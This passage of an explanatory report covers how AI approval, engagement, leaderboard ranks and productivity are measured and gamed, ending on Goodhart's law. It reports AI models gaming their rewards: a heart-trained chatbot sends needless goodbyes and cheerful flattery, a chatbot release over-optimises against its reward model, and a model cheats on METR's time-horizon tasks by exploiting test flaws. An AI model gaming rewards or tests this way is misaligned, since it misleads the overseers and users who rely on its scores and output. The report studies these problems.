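The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a reply from Meta AI would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received one, so a million random messages would contain about 1,000 hearts, too few for training. The researchers instead built a set of a million examples in which 10% had a heart. Each example contained the latest prompt, the reply, and up to ten turns of earlier conversation.

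Given one reply with a heart and one without, the classifier scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score for replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the researchers hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the correlation would hold for models trained to do so.

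The classifier was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users rarely reward a refusal. Trying to filter such cases out of the data made little difference. The researchers concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for tone and style, and they used a separate reward for safety.

#### The three versions and the live test

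The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward learned from annotators' choices and 0.3 to a safety reward. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Training used best-of-N sampling, with four replies per prompt, and a KL penalty.

Meta then compared the versions in an A/B test, in which each answered at least a million prompts.

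| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 100 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 110 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 128 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% gain took hearts from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, or about one more heart per 3,600 replies. An effect of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same users. If a few people give hearts freely, the true interval could be wide enough to include zero.

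Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because the helpfulness reward uses the Bradley–Terry formula and its zero point is arbitrary. The reward gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is more informative. Taken at face value, it means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 times in 100. The loss is modest, but it affects the assistant's replies generally, and the gain was 28 hearts per 100,000. Safety violations on a set of test prompts also rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.7%.

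#### Saying goodbye

The aggressive version used the word "bye" about four times as often as the baseline. Messages containing the word were twice as likely as others to get a heart in the training data, because people tend to give hearts when they end a chat on a good note. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and got a warm goodbye each time. In another example, the model replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

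The additional goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. If a reply with "bye" has a 0.2% chance of a heart and other replies have 0.1%, the additional goodbyes account for about 0.002 of the 0.028 percentage points gained. Most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely tone. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. It is harder to decide whether this is gaming, because some lonely users may have enjoyed the warmer replies, and a heart doesn't show whether a user benefited from a reply or only enjoyed it.

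Han and colleagues suggest a fix but leave it to future work. A developer could count predicted hearts only when a reply already scores highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the rewards together. A goodbye would then earn this reward when the user is leaving, but not in reply to "hello".

A reward for continuing the conversation would have had the opposite effect. Users are less likely to write again within ten minutes of a goodbye, so the farewells that earned hearts would have lost points, and the follow-up questions that disappeared would presumably have become more common. Hearts and continued conversation are both treated as signs of approval, even though rewarding hearts favours ending conversations too soon and rewarding continuation favours prolonging them when users want to leave.

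### Training social chatbots for engagement

Meta's character team aimed directly at engagement. It released 15 versions of its model between March 2024 and March 2025, the first seven before the public launch in July 2024, and judged each later one in a seven-day A/B test. Nie and colleagues define two metrics. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which people used the product, counting those who never did. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all. For *n* people in a test of *D* days,

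$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{D} \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of people with } S_i>0}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the number of days on which person *i* was active and *S*ᵢ is that person's total use, for instance messages sent.

Suppose that in one week Ana sends 140 messages across all seven days, Ben sends 12 across three days, and Cy sends none. Breadth is (7/7 + 3/7 + 0)/3, or 48%, and depth is 152/2, or 76 messages. If Ben had disliked the new model and never used it, breadth would fall to 33%, but depth would rise to 140. A release can therefore raise depth by driving away casual users, which is a good reason to report both measures.

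#### The training cycle

Nobody can train a model directly on whether people will use it more next week, so the team works toward increased use in rounds. Each round starts with conversations from the current release. The team filters them for safety and privacy, thins out near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample, so that a few popular characters don't dominate. Raters then choose between replies, and the team trains Bradley–Terry reward models on their choices.

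The next model is trained first on replies that score highly, then by reinforcement learning against the reward model. If it passes the offline checks, it goes into an A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. The new conversations provide data for the next round of training.

The repetition is needed because the reward model becomes outdated. A model trained on choices up to September 2024 correctly predicted later choices in live chats only 50% to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Training the chatbot by reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest release also produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training it on prompts from older releases.

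#### Results after launch

The table shows how each of the eight releases after launch changed from the version then in use. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's, first in conversations with users and then in conversations with internal testers.

| Release | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model wins, users | Reward-model wins, internal |
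|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven successes out of eight releases, which is correct for each metric separately. Only six releases gained on both metrics, because V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. In four of those six, both gains were larger than chance would easily explain. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different releases.

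Some of the gains also came from image generation rather than better conversation. V9 introduced images on request. In an A/B test against text-only chat, that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole V9 release did. V10 let the model decide when to add an image.

The model also became better at following instructions, with the share of replies that broke a character's instructions falling from 26.6% to 7.5% before launch. But V14 scored only 55.8% on a test of basic programming, compared with 86.0% for the general model Meta started from, though this may not matter to people who chat with fictional characters. The report describes the product as serving entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but it includes no measure of whether anyone was happier or less lonely after a week of heavier use.

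#### The release that failed

The reward model used to train V12 scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations with users, the highest rate of any release, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. With real users, V12 brought no gain in breadth and a loss in depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed V12 towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably.

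After that, the team treated a very high win rate as a warning. It set a ceiling of 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began to watch for differences between the two sets of conversations. The ceiling doesn't fit the results very well, since V11 had already exceeded it and done well. V14 also exceeded it, reaching 68.1% after the team adopted the rule, and had the largest gain in breadth of all. The difference between the two rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other release, though one failure is weak evidence for any rule.

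The team also guards against superficial tricks by keeping test conversations apart from training conversations, comparing win rates from two kinds of reward model, and tracking features such as length, lists and emoji in preferred and rejected replies. When the researchers hid all emoji from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training, because the chatbot was copying them from earlier turns of the conversation. The team now cleans up the training prompts as well.

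As a last safeguard, the character team used two user signals, predicted thumbs and predicted continuation, only to help select replies for the earlier stage of training, because it judged them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues, at the same company, had used predicted hearts directly in the reward. The goodbyes suggest the character team was right to be careful, at least with classifiers of this quality.

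### How developers game public leaderboards

Approval also decides how models rank in public. The best-known ranking is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better reply. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote.

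The top models are very close on this scale. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the general text ranking for the week of 12 to 18 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points, Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1,507, and the 30th model had 1,476. Leaving ties aside, the leader would beat the runner-up in about 53 of 100 votes and the 30th model in about 57. A model could therefore move up many places by becoming slightly more charming.

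#### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in the Arena's ranking. Users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives the likely reason, which is that the Arena had tested a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one people could use. The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of that version's contests. They said in a statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, the ordinary Maverick did significantly worse when it entered the ranking.

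Meta had made the ranking less meaningful with a single custom model, and the damage could be measured openly. A developer can also gain an advantage with models it intends to release by entering many and publishing only one.

#### Picking the best of many

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million contests and found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main Arena leaderboard before the release of Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. A developer could see how each variant scored and publish only the best. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a competitor whose models also appear in the Arena.

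The best score among several variants tends to be too high, even if the variants are identical, because every score contains some luck. If 27 identical models each have a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score will be about 20 points above their true level on average. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine in between.

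*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates the effect, but its estimates conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 from twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. By LMArena's calculation, testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. The response also notes that the two scores for the identical model lay within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two scores that differ by chance will publish the higher one.

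Luck alone would produce a gain of roughly 11 points with that many votes. Any larger gain has to come from real differences between the variants, and LMArena considers such gains legitimate because the Arena has then helped a developer find its best model. That reasoning assumes that votes measure quality. If voters also reward flattery or a chatty style, testing 27 variants is an efficient way to find the most flattering one. The custom version of Maverick suggests that voters do reward these traits.

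*Why machines will still not rule the world (2026)* goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users with typical questions, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from Singh and colleagues, who studied access to testing and didn't check votes against an independent measure of quality. But the point about long tasks is fair, because the student could have voted for a reply within a minute, a month before she found out how useful her interviews were.

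#### Access to votes and data

Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received about 30%. In their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

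LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The objection has some force, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that the rules have been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories. Even when the same rules apply to everyone, large companies may use private testing more, since a company with dozens of candidate models has more to enter than a university group.

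A few votes can also change which model ranks first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two votes out of 57,477 was enough. In both votes, the leading model had lost to a much weaker one. The leaders must have been almost tied, so this doesn't make the whole ranking meaningless, but a company advertising first place may owe it to two unusual votes.

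#### Present practice

Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* and dated 30 April 2026, still allow developers to test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Developers receive the results privately, along with conversation data to help them improve their models, and may withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had instead asked for every score to be published and for a strict limit on variants, for example three at a time.

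Arena has also tightened other rules. If a developer tested a model before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. It removes a model given early access if the released version is different, which addresses the Llama 4 case. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

New votes on a selected variant remove the luck from its score, but not the effect of any preference for flattery that voters share. A variant that a developer picked for its appeal will therefore keep winning.

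## How task output and research productivity are measured

Hearts, votes and survey answers record what people think of a reply. Employers usually want to know how much more work their staff get done, and companies that sell assistants want to give them a figure. Task output is what a person or system produces with AI help, or the time it takes to produce it. It is in some ways more objective than approval, but the measured gain depends on the stage at which the work is counted, and can be seventeenfold at one stage and 30% at another.

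### Activity, output and outcome

Activity is what people do while they work, such as sending prompts, accepting suggestions or writing lines of code. Output is what they finish, such as a change to a program or a paper. An outcome is what the output achieves, for example software that people use or a finding that holds up. The student with the weak sample did plenty of activity and completed twenty interviews, but she couldn't use the interviews, so there was almost no outcome.

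Speeding up one stage of a task can increase finished output by a smaller proportion. If an assistant halves the time it takes to write code but colleagues still need a day to check each change, the team will finish less than twice as much. Some of the additional code may also be padding.

Most of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers' tools record almost every step. A developer saves a small set of related changes as a commit. When a piece of work is ready, she opens a pull request so colleagues can review her changes and merge them into the project's shared code. The team keeps that code in a repository and periodically packages it as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

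### Feeling productive

GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely adopted assistant to suggest code as the programmer types. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared several measures of Copilot usage with developers' survey answers about their own productivity, to find one that reflected the tool's benefit. The acceptance rate, which is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown, matched the answers best. It did better than measures of persistence, or how much accepted code stayed in the file.

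This surprised the researchers, but they concluded that it made sense because "coding is not typing". A suggestion that the programmer later rewrites may still have given her the idea. The explanation is plausible, but they compared the acceptance rate with how productive programmers felt, so the study shows only which figure best predicts that feeling.

The acceptance rate is also easy to raise. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and the programmer accepts 30. If the tool's developer hides all but the 40 safest suggestions and the programmer accepts 20 of those, the rate rises from 30% to 50%, but she loses ten suggestions she would have used.

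*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared what programmers liked with what helped them. In the study, 243 people each wrote code with one of seven language models, through either autocomplete or chat. Models with better benchmark scores made programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the scores. But the programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. A company that chose between these models by asking its programmers would have had no good reason to expect to get the most useful one. The models are long out of date, so this finding is mainly a reason to measure both preference and performance.

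### METR's trials with experienced developers

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, some of them with Copilot. Becker, Rush and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), report the speed-up from Copilot as 56%, but object that the task was unlike most programming and probably resembled much of the model's training data. They also criticise studies of real work that count lines of code, commits or pull requests, because AI can raise all three by writing wordier code or splitting a job into pieces.

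Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, designed a trial to avoid both problems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects. The tasks took two hours on average, and the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

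The result is the percentage change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

A negative number means AI saved time. Because the developers had listed their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't improve the result by splitting a task in two or writing more lines.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
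| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that takes the developers an hour without AI would therefore take them about 71 minutes with it, but they believed it took 48. The measured times came from their own records of how long they had spent on each task, so they probably knew how long a task took but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Someone who tells a survey that an assistant saved her two hours also has to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

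The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement. With 16 developers, the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. Becker and colleagues also examined 21 possible explanations, including flaws in the experiment, and found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear on the rest. The developers were experts working on code they knew very well, with tools from early 2025, and fewer than half had used Cursor before.

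#### Why the follow-up failed

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

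Some people refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving tasks out of a study can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts that time by 5%. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Using AI for all ten cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19. If she keeps the tenth task out of the study, METR measures a saving of 5%.

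METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI. Others started an agent (a system that works through a task by itself) and did something unrelated while it ran, so it was no longer clear how many hours a task had taken.

METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up by early 2026, and by more than its figures show, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much. Its alternative study designs also have drawbacks. Giving everyone the same set tasks would make the work artificial again, as in the web-server exercise. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but would make recruitment even harder.

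### A company that set out to double its pull requests

Without a randomised comparison, researchers have to rely on records of ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed case. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month. It gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

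Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they first used the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. About 12% came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest came with continued use. The estimated gain depends a lot on the method. When they treated adoption as a single step, their estimates ranged from 14% to 42%, and the lower ones were not clearly different from zero.

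#### Did the engineers game the target?

Engineers could easily hit such a target by splitting one pull request into two, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. There was a small jump of about 10% when the target was announced, but most of the rise followed each developer's own use of AI. Features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, so the engineers weren't filling their quota with routine upkeep. They worked about one more day a month, but that explains at most a fifth of the gain.

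These checks are convincing evidence against splitting but weaker evidence against padding, because a wordy AI would also produce longer pull requests. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the additional code accomplishes.

Some companies pressure employees simply to use AI. He and colleagues cite Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. A usage target is even easier to game than an output target, since anyone can set an agent to work on something pointless. Even without gaming, such a target would have misled this company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold per developer, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

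#### Who checked the code

The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

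Together, these figures mean that the number of pull requests no person had looked at rose about ninefold. The official metric did not show this increase because it counts a merged pull request the same whether or not anyone has read it.

The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures would miss security holes, service failures and code that nobody understands well enough to change two years later.

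In open-source projects, a merge is weak evidence that AI-assisted code is good. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Projects also approved AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

Reviewing AI-written code may take more effort than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. Either way, the reviewer does the extra work while the author's output count goes up.

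### Code written and software used

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains into later stages of software development. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts many projects' code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

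| Measure | Level after adoption, with no AI as 1 |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could truthfully report that AI multiplied its developers' code output by 17 or that it increased the same developers' releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a weak-link model. What a stage produces depends on the work arriving from the stage before and on the human effort applied to it, and neither can easily replace the other. In a simplified version, with *X* for the arriving code and *H* for human effort,

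$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponents come from their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other (0 would mean not at all). The equal weights are only for illustration. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code raises *Y* to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and more code can't raise it above that unless people also do more.

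The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review also became the constraint at Anthropic, which makes Claude, as Claude wrote more code.

Even after software is released, people may not want it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in all but SourceForge, where it barely changed. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, judged from ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

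The additional apps may be poor, or good apps may take longer to find when there are more of them, and the data can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The study also excludes software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where AI could be helping more. People may also take up AI tools just as they start a busy project. Matching can't rule this out, though adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption.

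### Counting papers

People often measure research productivity by counting papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. They built a detector that compares an abstract's wording with that of human-written abstracts and of versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They treated an author as having adopted AI from the month of their first flagged paper.

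After that month, authors posted 36.2% more papers than similar non-adopters on arXiv, which is strongest in physics, mathematics and computing. The increase was 52.9% on bioRxiv, for biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, for the social sciences and law. The increase was largest for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, which would make sense if the models mainly make it easier to write in a second language.

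Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this method produces an apparent gain even when there is none. This happens because an author can be counted as adopting AI only in a month when she posts a paper.

Suppose an author has a 50% chance of posting one paper in any month, and the detector flags 30% of papers at random. Her supposed adoption is dated by her first flagged paper, so the months before it can include only papers that weren't flagged. This excludes some of the months when she posted a paper. She therefore averages 0.35/0.85, or 0.41, papers a month before the supposed adoption and 0.5 after it. Her output seems to rise by 21%, although nothing about her work has changed.

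Renault and colleagues reran the analysis of arXiv with detectors that couldn't detect AI. In separate tests, they flagged papers at random, flagged abstracts containing ordinary words such as "theory" or "from", and moved the whole study to the years before ChatGPT. They also reversed the detector, so that it flagged the abstracts least like AI writing. Every version produced a gain in output, and the original 36.2% fell within the range of these gains. The published percentages are therefore no guide to the size of the effect, though this doesn't show that language models leave scientists' output unchanged.

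In the same paper, Kusumegi and colleagues also found that papers written without AI were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if their prose was more complex, while AI-assisted papers were less likely to be. Scores from expert reviewers at a large machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Renault and colleagues did not examine this relationship.

Complex, polished writing used to be a rough sign of care because it was hard to produce. Language models have made it easy to produce, so an editor who still takes it as a sign of quality will favour some of the weaker papers. Publication is a crude measure of quality, since many papers hadn't had time to be published when the data ended in June 2024, but that alone wouldn't reverse the relationship between complex writing and quality.

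### How AI companies rate their own research automation

AI companies are particularly interested in research productivity because they use their models to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much this speeds up AI development. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But rerunning someone else's analysis is a small part of research, so Anthropic turns to evidence from inside the company. The argument is sound, but outsiders cannot check that evidence.

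In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which gives the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic chose what counts as leading and acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's work, the index will be too high. If each new version overrates it more, the index will rise even when Claude leads no more of the work than before.

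Even when rated perfectly, the share of work led by Claude can mislead, because it doesn't measure the work's value unless the raters weigh that too. If a laboratory with 100 projects led by people added 35 small ones led by Claude, Claude would lead 26% of the projects. The people would be doing exactly what they did before, and the laboratory might be learning very little more.

OpenAI measured its progress by a milestone, and published *Research acceleration* (2026) alongside its announcement that it had built an "automated research intern". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and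 judged whether it had met the goal.

The best-known figure behind the claim is that OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The agents may spend some of those days on dead ends.

These companies may exaggerate to sell their products, but a high number can also serve as a warning. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist published a post at the same time calling for companies to slow down because faster progress was creating new dangers. High numbers need an outside check in both cases.

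### Research graded by people who know the answer

Peer review, the usual outside check on research, is a poor way to test an AI system. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

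This makes acceptances easy to inflate, because papers are now cheap to generate. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and needn't mention the others. By contrast, the paper on the AI Scientist-v2 system disclosed that its developers had submitted three papers to a workshop and that one had met the bar for acceptance.

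Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect data unlike a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

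The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The agents did very well when judged by activity. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault by themselves. Each also finished a paper, though both papers exceeded the page limit. But the agents failed at the research itself. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

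Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI review tool never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. A developer who relied only on the outside reviewer would have recorded two successes.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan further runs with newer models. The result describes agents as of mid-2026, but it shows that an agent can produce a finished paper that falls far short of answering its research question.

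### When the model games the test

METR also measures how long a task a model can complete by itself. It gives the model tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The estimate depends on what counts as success. A model can sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and counting those passes as successes inflates the estimate.

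METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. Anthropic reports that when an earlier model reached at least 16 hours, METR said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The two larger figures are therefore well above the range the test can measure.

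Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure may underrate a model that might have completed the task honestly without the shortcut. For someone who needs the work done, counting it as failure is more useful, because the task still has to be done afterwards.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in their agents' records and found no significant cheating. The agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because no automatic score decided whether the agents had succeeded, so they had less to exploit.

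### Measures that are harder to inflate

The measures that resist inflation best in these studies have a fixed task or an independent judge, and they are slow.

| Measure | Why it is hard to inflate | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Time on tasks listed before a random draw | Splitting tasks or writing more code gains nothing | About 490 hours of paid work for METR's 246 tasks, and volunteers willing to work without AI |
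| Use of released software | Releasing more apps doesn't create more users | At least three months after launch |
| Grading by authors of an unpublished paper on the same question | The answer isn't online, and the graders have spent months on the question | Six days for each agent, then days of expert reviewing |

All of these measures can be gamed. A company can buy downloads, and a laboratory could run many agents and show the graders only the best paper. But these tricks take more effort than asking a model for longer code, and other people are more likely to notice them.

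The most direct measure of research productivity is whether findings hold up, but that can take years to learn, and AI models change every few months. Kusumegi and colleagues' preprint data ended in June 2024, their paper appeared in December 2025, and Renault and colleagues published the correction in August 2026. By then, scientists were using much more capable models, and nobody had yet reliably measured how much the old ones had helped.

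## Why a measure fails when it is optimised

Hearts, acceptance rates and paper counts can all track something useful while nobody is trying to raise them, but the link weakens once a developer selects or trains for the number. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term Goodhart effect for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It describes four mechanisms that can cause this, and several can operate at once.

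### Four ways a proxy separates from its target

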